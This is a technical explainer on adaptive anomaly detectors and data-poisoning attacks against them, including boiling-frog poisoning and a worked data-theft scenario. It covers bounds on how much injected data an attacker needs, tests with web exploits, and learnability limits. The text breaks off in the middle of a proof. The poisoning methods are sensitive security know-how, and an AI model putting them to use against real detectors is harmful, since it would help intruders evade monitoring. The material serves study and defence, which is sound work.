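# Anomaly detection against unseen attacks, and the conflict between adapting to legitimate change and resisting injected data

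## What anomaly detection is, and why a detector has to keep learning

An anomaly detector learns a model of normal data and flags whatever departs from it by more than a threshold. Engineers use them to check jet engines for odd vibrations. In computer security, they monitor network traffic, running programs, user accounts and, more recently, the text that goes into and out of language models. They are attractive in security because they can in principle catch an attack that nobody has seen before. But normal activity changes, so a detector has to keep learning from new data, some of which may come from an attacker.

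### Signatures and anomalies

The main alternative is signature detection, which matches activity against descriptions of known attacks. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2007, gives the example of a known piece of malware that arrives by e-mail with the subject line "Free pictures!" and an attachment named freepics.exe. The signature looks for those two strings. If the attacker renames the file freepics2.exe, a signature that looks for freepics.exe no longer matches.

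Signatures work very well against the attacks they describe. But each attack needs its own signature, as Bellovin and Matsuzaki point out in *Anomaly Detection*, a set of teaching slides, and nobody can write one for an attack that does not exist yet. Signatures also take time to produce, because somebody has to notice the new attack, get a sample, find a pattern that matches it without matching harmless traffic, and send that pattern to every machine that needs it. Until then, a defender who has only signatures is open to the attack. In the strict sense, an attack is unseen if nothing of its kind appears in the data the defender has recorded or trained on. A wholly new way of breaking into a server clearly meets this definition, while the renamed attachment is a borderline case.

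Anomaly detection starts with a description of normal use. James Anderson suggested in a 1980 technical report that intruders would depart from a user's established habits, and Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) turned the idea into a general model. Denning assumed that anyone exploiting a system's weaknesses has to use the system abnormally, so abnormal patterns of use reveal a break-in. Someone guessing passwords, for instance, produces an unusual number of failed logins. SRI, a Californian research institute, built an early detector on this principle called NIDES, which kept a profile of expected behaviour for each user, group and remote host and continued to adjust those profiles while in use.

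Anomaly detection relies heavily on Denning's assumption and on others that come with it. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) lists them: normal data must fall within a region that has definite boundaries, the training data must be free of attacks, attacks must be rare and look different from normal data, and anything that looks different must be an attack. All of these are doubtful on a live network. Hostile scanning now makes up a large part of background traffic, and the measurable features of attacks overlap heavily with those of harmless connections. Any given alarm is most probably false. Researchers still dispute how often anomaly detectors catch unseen attacks in practice, but the method is appealing because it requires no knowledge of the attack.

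### The simplest detector

A detector needs numbers to work on. For a network connection these might be its duration, the bytes sent and the count of failed logins, which together make the connection a point x in a space with three dimensions. The simplest detector, which Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, take as their subject, computes the mean of n training points:

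c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

The anomaly score of a new point x is its distance from this centre, ‖x − c‖. The detector flags x when the score exceeds a threshold r, so everything it accepts lies in a ball of radius r around c. Normal data seldom form a ball, but replacing the ordinary distance with one computed from a kernel function, a standard mathematical tool, lets the same rule produce much more irregular boundaries. The method is crude, but several practical intrusion detectors have relied on it, and it is simple enough to prove results about.

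Such a detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless events it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of attacks it misses. With c fixed, a smaller r catches more attacks but also flags more harmless events. Defenders cannot bring both rates to zero by tuning r unless attacks and normal data are completely separate.

The false positive rate is easy to misread because harmless events vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose a network produces a million harmless events and ten attacks a day, and its detector has a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The detector will raise 1,000 false alarms a day and at most ten true ones, so at least 99 in 100 alarms will be false. This is why Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's current taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, describe anomaly detection as needing very low rates of both kinds of error. They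 add that trying to meet all of these demands at once makes a model more susceptible to attack.

### Why normal changes, and what updating means

Network traffic varies with the time of day, and the sequence of requests that programs make to an operating system depends on which applications are running. Over longer periods, a company hires people, installs new software or moves its files to another provider. Legitimate distribution shift means any such change over time in normal, harmless data; many researchers call it concept drift. Some behavior looks like a change only because it did not occur during training. The NIST guide gives the example of a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If the job did not run while the detector was learning, its next run is likely to set off an alarm.

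A frozen detector, whose model doesn't change after its first training, becomes less accurate as normal data move away from c. It raises more false alarms and, less visibly, misses attacks that resemble last year's routine, because the ball still covers that routine even if nobody in the office works that way any more.

An adaptive detector is one that its operator retrains or updates on data arriving during use. For the mean-and-radius detector the arithmetic is short. If the detector remembers everything it has ever accepted, then n goes up by one with each new point x, and the centre moves to

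c′ = c + (x − c) / n

Each arrival counts for less than the one before. After a million points, a new one moves the centre by a millionth of its distance from c, so a detector of this kind barely follows a change in office routine. The usual remedy is to hold n constant and discard an old point whenever a new one comes in:

c′ = c + (x − x_old) / n

The number n is then the memory window, the number of data points used to compute the current model of normal. Kloft and Laskov consider discarding the oldest point, a random point, or the point nearest to the new one. Another option is to subtract the current mean instead of a real point, which avoids storing the data. Whatever the rule, a short window lets the model follow change quickly because each recent point has more influence.

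Larger models have no single centre to move, but their operators must also decide how much the newest data should count. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) describes several ways of updating them, including retraining from scratch as each new batch of data arrives and continuing to train an existing neural network without resetting its weights. Some operators update on a schedule, while others use a drift detector, a method that signals when incoming data no longer resemble the training data. According to *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), the detector is often a statistical test that compares two samples, and its signal can trigger either retraining or an alarm.

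A detector that keeps learning also needs a rule for which new data to train on. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) studies the same ball-shaped detector under a cautious rule that adds a new point to the training set only if the current model classes it as normal. This stops an attacker from shifting the centre with a burst of extreme values, but it does not keep out values that are only slightly unusual.

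### Poisoning and evasion

Poisoning means adding data to the stream so that the detector learns to behave as the attacker wants. Suppose an attack A lies outside the ball. The attacker sends harmless points just inside the boundary, on the line from the centre c to A. The detector accepts and learns from them, which shifts the ball slightly towards A. The attacker repeats this at each new boundary until the ball contains A, then launches A. The natural measure of progress is the displacement, which is the distance the centre has moved towards A in units of the radius r.

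In the usual threat model, the attacker can add data but cannot alter what the defender has already stored. Kloft and Laskov compare this to having "append" permission without "write" permission. For example, anyone can add lines to a public web server's log by sending it requests, but changing yesterday's lines requires breaking into the server. This limit allows the defender to keep trusted reference data, meaning data known to be free of attacker influence and stored apart from the live stream. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning more broadly, including attacks that modify existing training samples.

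Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the exact state of the model at every moment. Assuming knowledge of the algorithm is ordinary security practice, since a defence should not depend on keeping its workings secret. They justify assuming knowledge of the model's state by pointing out that an attacker who can listen to the same traffic can train a nearly identical copy. The attacker also controls a fraction ν of the incoming training data, which may be small on a busy server. Whether poisoning is easy or practically impossible depends heavily on limits on the attacker's control, such as this one.

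Slow poisoning, which many researchers call a boiling-frog attack, proceeds in small steps that the detector accepts as normal. The NIST guide described it in 2007 when comparing fixed profiles with ones that adjust constantly. An attacker occasionally performs a little malicious activity and slowly increases it, and if the increase is gradual enough, the activity becomes part of the profile. The guide calls this evasion, but most later writers use that word more strictly, to mean disguising an attack so that it is accepted by a detector the attacker has not altered.

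Barreno and colleagues built their 2006 taxonomy around this distinction. They call attacks on training causative, and attacks on a detector in use, which leave its training alone, exploratory. They also divide attacks by the damage intended. Integrity attacks aim to cause false negatives, so that an intrusion gets through, and availability attacks aim to cause so many errors that the system becomes useless. A third scale runs from attacks that need one particular intrusion to get through to those for which any will do. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the classes with a spam filter. The table uses its examples, except for the junk-data attack in the last cell, which Kloft and Laskov describe.

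| | Aim: missed attacks | Aim: false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack on training** | Send harmless messages built from the words of a planned spam, so that the retrained filter lets the spam through | Send spam padded with ordinary words, so that the retrained filter blocks ordinary mail |
| **Attack on use** | Obfuscate the spam so that the existing filter accepts it | Send junk that sets off alarms until the operator switches the system off |

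The first cell matters most for adaptive detectors, and the 2010 paper gives an example. A spammer who wants to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", which is sensible advice. Both messages contain the same words, so a filter that checks only which words occur will accept the pitch once it has learned to accept the advice. The trick works only if the filter retrains on the advice before the campaign begins, and it may fail if the pitch contains a word that strongly indicates spam, such as "Viagra".

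A frozen detector finishes training before it is used, so an attacker who arrives later can only try to evade or flood it. If the attacker was present during training, the malicious activity may already be part of the profile, which the NIST guide calls a common problem. An adaptive detector keeps training while in use, so an event it examines today may be training data tomorrow. Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that continuous learning lets a detector follow long-term change but also gives an adversary the chance to shape that change. They describe a tension between constraint and flexibility. The more a learner relies on prior knowledge rather than incoming data, the harder it is to mislead and the more slowly it adapts.

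### The growing uploads

An office might send 40 gigabytes of files to a cloud storage provider every night, with a detector that flags any upload whose size differs from the mean by more than 15 gigabytes. If the uploads then grow by 3 per cent a week, they will reach 186 gigabytes after a year.

A frozen detector's mean stays at 40 gigabytes, so it raises an alarm every night from the eleventh week, when the upload passes 55 gigabytes. An adaptive detector with a memory window of 28 nights raises no alarm, because each night's upload is at most about 8 per cent above the mean of the previous 28. That gap is about 3 gigabytes in the early weeks and 13 at the end of the year. But a jump from 40 to 186 gigabytes in one night would have set off the adaptive detector too.

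One explanation is that the office has bought a new backup system. Each week the technician moves a few more people onto it, which adds their folders to the nightly upload. If so, the frozen detector has produced more than nine months of false alarms, and the adaptive one has done what its owner wanted.

The other explanation is that an intruder controls the machine that runs the uploads and wants to steal the 146-gigabyte customer database. The intruder pads the nightly upload with worthless files, adding 3 per cent to its size each week, and after a year replaces the padding with the database. The upload that night is still 186 gigabytes. In this case, the frozen detector has been right since the eleventh week, and the adaptive one has learned to accept the theft. Both detectors have received the same upload sizes every night as they would have with the new backup system.

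## Theory: how far injected data can move a detector that keeps learning

The intruder in the upload example needed a year. For the mean-and-radius detector, fairly simple algebra gives the amount of injected data such an attack takes. That amount depends on how much past data the detector keeps, how much of the incoming data the attacker supplies, and how far outside the ball the attack initially lies.

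Blaine Nelson began this line of work at Berkeley, after building a detector for e-mail viruses with several colleagues. In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) admits that the group had never considered that someone might contaminate the detector's training data. In *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) trace the analysis that followed to Nelson's 2005 thesis and a 2006 paper by Nelson and Anthony Joseph.

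### The attacker's best point

The detector starts with n harmless points and trains only on new points that it accepts. Its radius r stays fixed. Kloft and Laskov justify this by arguing that operators usually set the threshold by hand after looking at false alarms, and that an attacker could also poison a learned radius. For now, we also assume that every new point comes from the attacker once the attack begins.

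The attacker injects points at the edge of the ball, on the line from c to A, because no other points move the centre as far towards A. To see why, let a be the direction from c to A, written as a vector of length one. With a window of n points, an injected point x moves the centre by (x − c)/n. The detector ignores anything further than r from c, so no single point can move the centre by more than r/n. The attacker gets the whole of that movement, aimed straight at A, by choosing

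x = c + r·a

Any other acceptable point either pushes partly sideways or pushes less hard. Kloft and Laskov note that taking the largest possible step each time is also the best long-run plan here, at least when the detector keeps every point or discards the current mean. This is not always true in similar problems.

If A starts D radii outside the surface of the ball, the attack succeeds when the displacement reaches D. We still have to count the steps this takes.

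### Unlimited memory

If the detector never discards a point, the first injected point is one of n + 1 and moves the centre by 1/(n + 1) radii, the second moves it by 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i injected points the displacement is

1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The inequality holds because the sum is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n and n + i. Turning it round gives the attacker's minimum effort:

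i ≥ n(e^D − 1)

Nelson and Joseph found this exponential bound in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov later proved it in a different way. Moving the detector each additional radius takes about e (roughly 2.7) times as many injected points as the previous one.

In the upload example, the mean had to rise from 40 gigabytes to 171, or about 8.7 radii, before the detector would accept the theft. If the detector had started with 28 nights of data and kept every night after that, the intruder would have needed about 174,000 nights, or some 475 years. An honest office whose backups grew as fast as the detector allowed would also have had to wait that long for the mean to rise as far.

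Nelson's original model also covers a detector that retrains in batches. The attacker has M points to spend over T retrainings and has to decide how many to put into each batch. Spending them all at once moves the centre by less than one radius, however large M is, because every accepted point lies within one radius of the old centre. But points spent early also weigh the centre down and make it harder to move later. Nelson showed that this is the same problem as stacking blocks at the edge of a table so that they lean out as far as possible. The best plan makes the training set grow by the same ratio at each retraining, and the cost is then

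M = n[(1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1]

With n = 1,000 and an attack three radii outside the ball (D = 3), an attacker cannot succeed within three retrainings, however many points are injected. The attacker needs 255,000 injected points with four retrainings and about 34,400 with ten. As retraining becomes more frequent, the number needed falls towards n(e^D − 1), or about 19,086. Infrequent retraining is therefore a modest defence, though it also delays the detector's response to legitimate change.

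Barreno and colleagues point out that a smaller radius also helps, because the attacker's steps are fractions of the radius. But a smaller radius causes more false alarms.

### A fixed window

The exponential bound depends on the detector becoming steadily harder to move. Kloft and Laskov object that this defeats the purpose of updating it, so in 2012 they published a full analysis of detectors with a fixed memory window.

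Their main proof concerns the rule that subtracts the current mean whenever a new point comes in. The weight of a new point then stays at 1/n forever. Each injected point adds 1/n to the displacement, which after i points is simply

D = i/n

The number of points the attacker must inject now grows in proportion to the distance. The table gives this number for n = 1,000, rounded to the nearest whole number.

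| Distance of the attack outside the ball, in radii | Unlimited memory | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.058 | 60 | 58 |
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Moving the detector by three radii takes more than six times as many injected points with unlimited memory as with limited memory. Moving it by 0.18 radii takes only 17 more, 197 instead of 180, because e^D − 1 is nearly equal to D when the distance D is small. The value of unlimited memory as a defence therefore depends on how far the detector must move to accept real attacks.

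Discarding a random point gives the same result on average, since the average position of a random point is the mean. Kloft and Laskov say that discarding the oldest point can be analysed similarly, but they only sketch the argument, and working through the model gives a faster attack. While the detector is still discarding its original harmless points, each injected point replaces one that lies well behind the current mean, so the displacement, measured in radii, grows as (1 + 1/n)^i − 1 after i injected points. Once the original points are gone, the displacement settles to a rate of about two radii per n injected points. With n = 1,000, moving the mean by three radii takes about 1,670 injected points instead of 3,000. This matters because dropping the oldest data is probably the most natural way to keep a detector up to date.

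Discarding the stored point nearest to the new one should preserve the variety of the training set. An attacker can then replace only points close to the injected one, so each replacement moves the centre less. Kloft and Laskov found no formula for this case, so they simulated it. They drew 100 training points from a bell-shaped distribution in between 2 and 100 dimensions and injected 500 attack points, choosing each one by solving an optimisation problem over the regions surrounding the stored points. The displacement still grew linearly. In two dimensions it grew about as slowly as under unlimited memory over the range they simulated, but it grew faster with more dimensions, and with many dimensions the rule was less secure than subtracting the mean. The regions around stored points are wide when data have many dimensions, as network data usually do, which leaves the attacker plenty of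 room to place attack points.

Without some limit on the attacker, all of these windows fail after a number of steps roughly proportional to the window length n.

### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

Suppose now that each new point comes from the attacker only with probability ν, and otherwise comes from a harmless source whose mean stays at the original centre. An attacker's point still pushes the centre forward by 1/n radii. A harmless point pulls it back, on average by D/n, because the centre is now D radii away from the harmless mean. The expected displacement after one more arrival is

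D + ν/n − (1 − ν)D/n

At first there is nothing to pull against. But the pull grows with D while the push stays the same, and the two balance when

D = ν/(1 − ν)

The expected displacement approaches this ceiling but never passes it. The ceiling is 0.053 radii when the attacker supplies 5 per cent of the traffic, 0.25 radii at 20 per cent, and one full radius at half. It equals the ratio of the attacker's points to harmless ones. It does not depend on n, so the length of the window affects only how soon the attacker approaches it. Unlimited memory leads to the same ceiling, but more slowly. This bound is therefore in a sense better for defenders than the exponential one, because an attacker below the critical share cannot pass the ceiling by continuing for longer.

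Solving for ν gives the smallest share that can reach an attack D radii outside the ball:

ν = D/(1 + D)

If the attacker controls a share ν of the traffic, an attack whose distance from the ball is greater than ν/(1 − ν) radii should fail. An attack at 0.18 radii therefore requires about 15.3 per cent of the traffic, and one at three radii requires 75 per cent. Kloft and Laskov print this inequality the wrong way round in their text, but their calculations use it correctly. Barreno and colleagues cite an older result of the same form. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that a learner that must keep its error rate below ε can in general tolerate a malicious share of less than ε/(1 + ε).

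Limiting the attacker's share of the arrivals also slows the attack. With n = 1,000 and a share of 16 per cent, the ceiling is 0.19 radii, and the expected displacement reaches 0.18 after about 3,450 arrivals, about 550 of which are the attacker's. An attacker who controlled every arrival would need 180 to reach the same displacement.

The ceiling holds for any window length, but only for the centre's expected displacement. The actual centre varies around that value, depending on where the harmless points happen to fall. Kloft and Laskov prove that this variation vanishes as the window grows, and in a simulation with n = 100,000 and a 5 per cent share, the centre followed the predicted curve closely. For shorter windows, their variance formula allows a standard deviation of up to about 0.024 radii when n = 1,000 and 0.075 when n = 100. The second figure is larger than the ceiling of 0.053,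 so an attacker who watches the detector may only have to wait until chance carries the centre past the ceiling. The formula gives an upper limit, however, and the true variation may be much smaller.

The other weakness is that ν is the attacker's share of the data behind one particular model. That share may be tiny if a single detector covers all the visitors to a website, but if the operator keeps a separate profile for each user or machine, an intruder who takes over an account may supply all the data for its profile. In that case, as in the upload example, there is no ceiling on how far the attacker can move the detector.

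Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to a wider range of learners in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*. They study an attacker who watches a model as it learns and supplies each data point with a fixed probability. One of their examples estimates a mean with a constant learning rate, which is the same calculation as the window that subtracts the current mean, with a learning rate of 1/n. They compute a certificate, which is an upper bound on the attacker's long-run average success, instead of deriving the best attack by hand. In tests on simple image classifiers with 1 to 5 per cent of the data poisoned, the damage from every attack they tried stayed below the certificate.

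Bose and colleagues' mean estimator requires the attacker's points to lie within a set distance of the true harmless mean, whereas Kloft and Laskov's detector measures that distance from its current centre. With the true mean as the reference point, the attacker can't use one step as the starting point for the next. The expected displacement is then at most ν times the permitted distance, so an attacker with 75 per cent of the data moves the mean by at most 0.75 times that distance on average, instead of three times. This defence requires the defender to know the true mean, and the true mean to stay fixed.

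### A limit on false alarms

The ceiling of ν/(1 − ν) also assumes that the detector trains on every harmless point, even after the ball has moved. But as the ball shifts towards A, some harmless points on the far side fall outside it. The detector rejects them, so they stop pulling the centre back and the attack speeds up.

Kloft and Laskov use this side effect as a defence. Rejected harmless points are false positives, so a rising false positive rate may mean that someone is moving the ball. They set a limit α on that rate. If the rate exceeds α, the operator turns off updates or, in the mathematical version, restores the original centre.

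While the rate stays below α, the attacker benefits in two ways. At most a fraction α of the harmless points stop pulling, and the ones that the detector still accepts lean towards the attack by at most α radii on average. Adding both effects to the earlier balance gives

D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

When α is zero, this equals the earlier ceiling. For an attacker with 5 per cent of the data, setting α to 0.5 per cent raises the ceiling from 0.053 radii to 0.058, and setting it to 5 per cent roughly doubles the ceiling to 0.108. The proof also requires harmless data to be symmetrical along the direction of the attack, because otherwise restoring the original centre could tend to help the attacker.

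A guard like this relies on measuring the false positive rate, but an operator doesn't automatically know which alarms are false. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data in a cache, for perhaps 24 hours, until there is enough for a confident estimate, but this still doesn't separate harmless events from attacks. In their own tests, they measured the rate on 500 requests they knew to be harmless, which amounts to having trusted reference data.

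### Tests on web traffic

To find out where real attacks lie, Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany. They used a random sample of 2,950 from the 145,069 requests collected, which averaged 489 bytes in length. For the attacks, they ran 69 variants of 20 real exploits from Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit. They represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contains, which puts it in a space with more than 16 million dimensions. Before any poisoning, the detector separated exploits from harmless requests very well in this space.

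Poisoning such a detector is harder in practice than in the geometric model, because the ideal point c + r·a may not correspond to any real request, and finding the closest request is computationally very hard. To get around this, Kloft and Laskov joined pieces of normal requests in suitable proportions and hid the result in a part of the request that the server ignores. Against a detector with 250 training points that discarded the nearest one, the attack progressed at about half the speed predicted for the simple window. It still succeeded for all 20 exploits after replacing 2 to 35 per cent of the training data, or roughly 5 to 88 requests.

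It took so few because the exploits lay very close to the ball. With 1,000 training points and a radius set to flag one harmless request in a thousand, the nearest exploit was 0.058 radii outside the ball and the furthest was 0.179. At these distances, unlimited memory barely helps the defender. The exponential bound is correct, but on this evidence it gives substantial protection only at distances well beyond those of the attacks that matter. A different representation of the traffic could put exploits further away, so these distances are specific to this detector and these 20 exploits.

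The bound on the attacker's share was more useful. It gave critical shares of between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent. Fifteen of the 20 exploits needed more than 13 per cent of the traffic, and the other five needed less than 10. Kloft and Laskov then simulated attacks on either side of the predicted line:

| Exploit | Distance in radii | Predicted critical share | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
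|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV (furthest) | 0.179 | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |
| ALT-N WebAdmin (nearest) | 0.058 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |

The paper's text gives the failed share for the second exploit as 0.45, but the graph shows 0.045. Security bounds are rarely this accurate on real data, although the paper reports such simulations for only two of the exploits. In this setting, 0.5 per cent was a workable limit for the guard. Allowing for that limit lowers the shares that the theory proves safe to about 5.0 and 14.8 per cent, and both simulations are still consistent with these lower figures.

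Kloft and Laskov conclude that the required share could be a serious obstacle on highly visible sites, where supplying so much traffic would probably require far too many resources. This seems right for a large site, but the same share is a much smaller obstacle on a small one. The Fraunhofer institute recorded about 14,500 requests a day. To reach the furthest exploit, an attacker would have to add 0.179 requests for each of those, or about 2,600 a day (one every 33 seconds). The nearest exploit would take about 840 a day, and an ordinary laptop could send either number.

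### When normal data move as well

All the results so far assume that the mean of the harmless data stays fixed. This was also true of the recorded traffic, because Kloft and Laskov drew the harmless requests at random from a single pool, which removed any trend over the ten days. But if the harmless mean never moved, nobody would need an adaptive detector, and the safest choice would be to train once on clean data.

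What happens when it does move can be calculated from the same model, although Kloft and Laskov do not do so. Let the harmless mean move by v radii with each observation, and suppose for the moment that no attacker is present. At each step the window that subtracts its current mean closes 1/n of the gap between its centre and the harmless mean, while the harmless mean moves a further v away. The gap stops growing when these are equal:

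lag = n·v

A shorter window follows the change more closely, and an attacker can move it more quickly. Suppose that the harmless mean moves by one radius every 10,000 observations:

| Memory window n | Lag, in radii | Injected points to move 0.18 radii | Injected points to move 3 radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 18 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 180 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1,800 | 30,000 |

The figures for injected points apply to an attacker with full control. In the last row the detector can no longer follow the harmless data at all, because at a lag of one radius it would reject a large part of that data and learn nothing from that part.

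Changing the rule for discarding points does not remove the trade-off. A window that drops its oldest point lags about half as much, because its points are n/2 observations old on average, but an attacker can move it about two radii per n points instead of one. Under either rule, the detector can't follow a legitimate change any faster than it would follow an attacker, because the limit comes from the weight of each point and the requirement that each new point lie inside the ball.

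Unlimited memory performs worst because each new point moves the centre less than the one before. The harmless mean keeps moving, so the lag keeps growing. Starting from 1,000 points and with the same rate of change, the centre is half a radius behind after about 9,100 observations. Nelson acknowledged in 2010 that the detector adapts less and less to ordinary shifts as data accumulate, which makes it considerably less useful. Nelson also called the assumption of full attacker control unrealistic. That assumption exaggerates the danger, while assuming a fixed mean hides the lag this defence causes.

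An attacker who controls only part of the data is still limited, but less strictly. Harmless points pull the centre towards the current harmless mean, so ν/(1 − ν) limits the centre's distance from that mean, not from the original one. If legitimate change moves normal traffic 0.1 radii towards the furthest web exploit, the remaining distance is 0.079 radii, and the critical share drops from 15.2 per cent to 7.3 per cent. This can happen without any action by the attacker, and a defender relying on an old calculation may not notice that the safe share has roughly halved.

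*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) describes a similar difficulty for a broader class of models. The learner receives a series of datasets, and a penalty discourages each update from moving the model too far from its previous state. If an attacker can poison a constant fraction of the datasets and shift their average, no choice of penalty guarantees that the error shrinks to zero as more datasets arrive, because a penalty strong enough to keep out the attack may also keep out legitimate change that looks the same. The mean-and-radius detector fits this result. Under a constant share of poisoned data, its centre settles at a distance of ν/(1 − ν) from the harmless mean, so its error is bounded but does not shrink to zero.

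Hu and Duan recover a guarantee in two cases. In the first, the noise is limited in size and averages to zero, so an attacker can't use it to push the model in a chosen direction. In the second, the attacker poisons only a fixed number K of the T datasets. Their defence compares consecutive updates and discards the last two if they jump, and the error then falls in proportion to K²/T. In a test on a series of 100 image datasets, it detected all ten that were poisoned. But the proof assumes that the same true parameters underlie every clean dataset, and the penalty grows stronger as data accumulate. The method is similar to unlimited memory, though more sophisticated, and it also depends on conditions staying the same.

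Genuine change can also trip the guard on false positives. When the harmless mean moves away from the centre, the detector starts to reject harmless points, just as it does when an attacker moves the centre away from the harmless mean. For a single measurement with a bell-shaped distribution and a radius that excludes one harmless point in a thousand, a gap of about 0.22 radii between the mean and the centre raises the false positive rate above 0.5 per cent. If the mean moves one radius per 10,000 observations, any window longer than about 2,200 points would eventually trip the guard with no attacker present. The guard would then turn off updates or restore an old centre, so the detector would stop adapting just when the data had begun to change. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the detector could trip the guard on purpose.

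Training only on accepted points has a similar flaw, which is easiest to see when the change is sudden. Suppose that an office replaces its software over a weekend and the harmless mean jumps by three radii. If harmless points lie within one radius of their new mean, even the closest is two radii from the old centre, well outside the ball. The detector rejects every point, so its centre does not move, and without intervention it will flag the new software for as long as the office uses it. An attacker with full control who moves the centre one step at a time needs 3,000 points to cover the same three radii with a window of 1,000, and sets off no alarm.

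## Theory: what the data stream alone cannot reveal

Some limits apply to every detector, although a model less crude than the mean-and-radius detector might well cope with an office that replaces its software over a weekend. A defender can't tell from a sample of normal data alone which departures from it are attacks, or from a changing stream alone whether the change is legitimate. Both judgments require an assumption or some information from outside the stream.

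### Every detector assumes where attacks lie

Suppose a detector must accept 95 per cent of normal events and flag the rest. For a single measurement with a bell-shaped distribution, it could flag both tails, only the upper tail, or a thin slice in the middle. All three rules have the same false positive rate, and the normal data provide no basis for choosing between them. The mean-and-radius detector flags the tails because its designers assumed that attacks lie far from the mean.

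Many other detectors estimate a probability density, which measures how closely normal data cluster around each point, and flag points where the density is low. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that which points are flagged depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose network connection durations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one second. Measured in seconds, the density at one millisecond is about 148 times the density at five seconds, so the five-second connection looks more suspicious. On a logarithmic scale, the density at five seconds is about 34 times the density at one millisecond, so the one-millisecond connection looks more suspicious. Network scans tend to produce very short connections and bulk theft long ones, so the choice of scale affects which of these attacks the detector is better at catching, even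 if it makes no explicit assumption about attacks.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible change of coordinates can reverse the ranking of points by density, or make the density equal everywhere so that no point stands out. Their result applies even to a perfect density model, so more training data would not help. Engineers may have good reasons to prefer certain coordinates, but those reasons are an assumption about attacks, which Le Lan and Dinh recommend stating openly.

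### When a detector can learn from normal data alone

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of a 2022 paper, studies which assumptions are strong enough to make such detection learnable. Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source than the training data. The paper considers sets of situations, each of which pairs one distribution of normal data with one distribution of anomalies. Detection is learnable over a set if a single algorithm, trained only on normal data, approaches the lowest error that its family of rules allows, at a guaranteed rate, in every situation in the set.

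If the set includes every possible situation, detection is not learnable, because normal data and attacks may overlap. For example, administrators and intruders might use the same remote-login tool. Whether flagging its use causes fewer errors than accepting it depends on how common the intruders are, which normal data don't show.

Even if normal events and attacks never overlap, a finite sample cannot show whether an event that has not yet occurred would be a rare normal event or an attack, because both situations could have produced the same sample. Fang and colleagues proved this impossibility for families of rules of limited complexity, which include neural networks of a fixed size. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extended the result to all rules. They also showed that if attacks make up a share π of events, no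 algorithm can guarantee an expected error below π(1 − π). For π = 1 per cent this is 0.99 per cent, while a detector that never flags anything has an error of 1 per cent.

Fang and colleagues conjectured that detection is learnable if the family of rules is simple enough for ordinary supervised learning and includes a rule that makes no errors. Garov and Chaudhuri disproved this with a family in which each rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. Normal data never contain the excluded number, and a finite sample rules out only finitely many candidates for it.

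Stronger assumptions make detection possible again. The table gives the main results. "Eventually" means that the algorithm succeeds with enough data, but nobody can say in advance how much is enough.

| Assumption | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| Normal data and attacks do not overlap | No |
| No overlap, and normal data fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions |
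| No overlap, a convex region, and normal data with a continuous density | Eventually |
| A gap of known width separates attacks from normal data | Eventually, or with a fixed sample size if the normal region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the density of either normal data or attacks has a known degree of smoothness | Same as for a known gap |

Fang and colleagues add that, when normal and anomalous data don't overlap and the neural networks are suitable, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Computer records meet this condition, but that helps little in practice because, without further assumptions, the defender would need to observe nearly every kind of normal record.

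Under the gap assumption, every attack lies more than a distance τ from all normal data, so a detector can simply accept everything within τ of a training point and never miss an attack. It avoids false alarms once the training points cover nearly all normal activity. In the worst case, covering a region 10τ wide takes on the order of a thousand points in three dimensions and 10²⁰ in twenty, although real data usually fill much less of the space.

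Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do better in practice than the theory predicts because benchmarks have favourable properties and no adversary chooses the test cases. In security, an adversary can look for attacks in the gap between normal data and known attacks. Kloft and Laskov's nearest web exploit was only 0.058 radii outside the ball, so this gap can be small even before anyone tries to close it.

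### The two-worlds argument

So far we have assumed that the distribution of normal data stays fixed. When it changes, the defender also has to deal with the fact that a legitimate cause and an attack can produce the same data, as with the nightly uploads. This is enough for a proof that covers every detector.

Consider an honest world and a hostile one, in which the stream has the same probability distribution. An event A then arrives, here the 186-gigabyte upload. It is harmless in the honest world and an attack in the hostile one. A detector is any rule that takes the stream and A as input and either accepts or flags A, possibly using random numbers. Let p be the probability that it accepts. Since the input has the same distribution in both worlds, p must also be the same in both, and so

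probability of a false alarm in the honest world = 1 − p

probability of a missed attack in the hostile world = p

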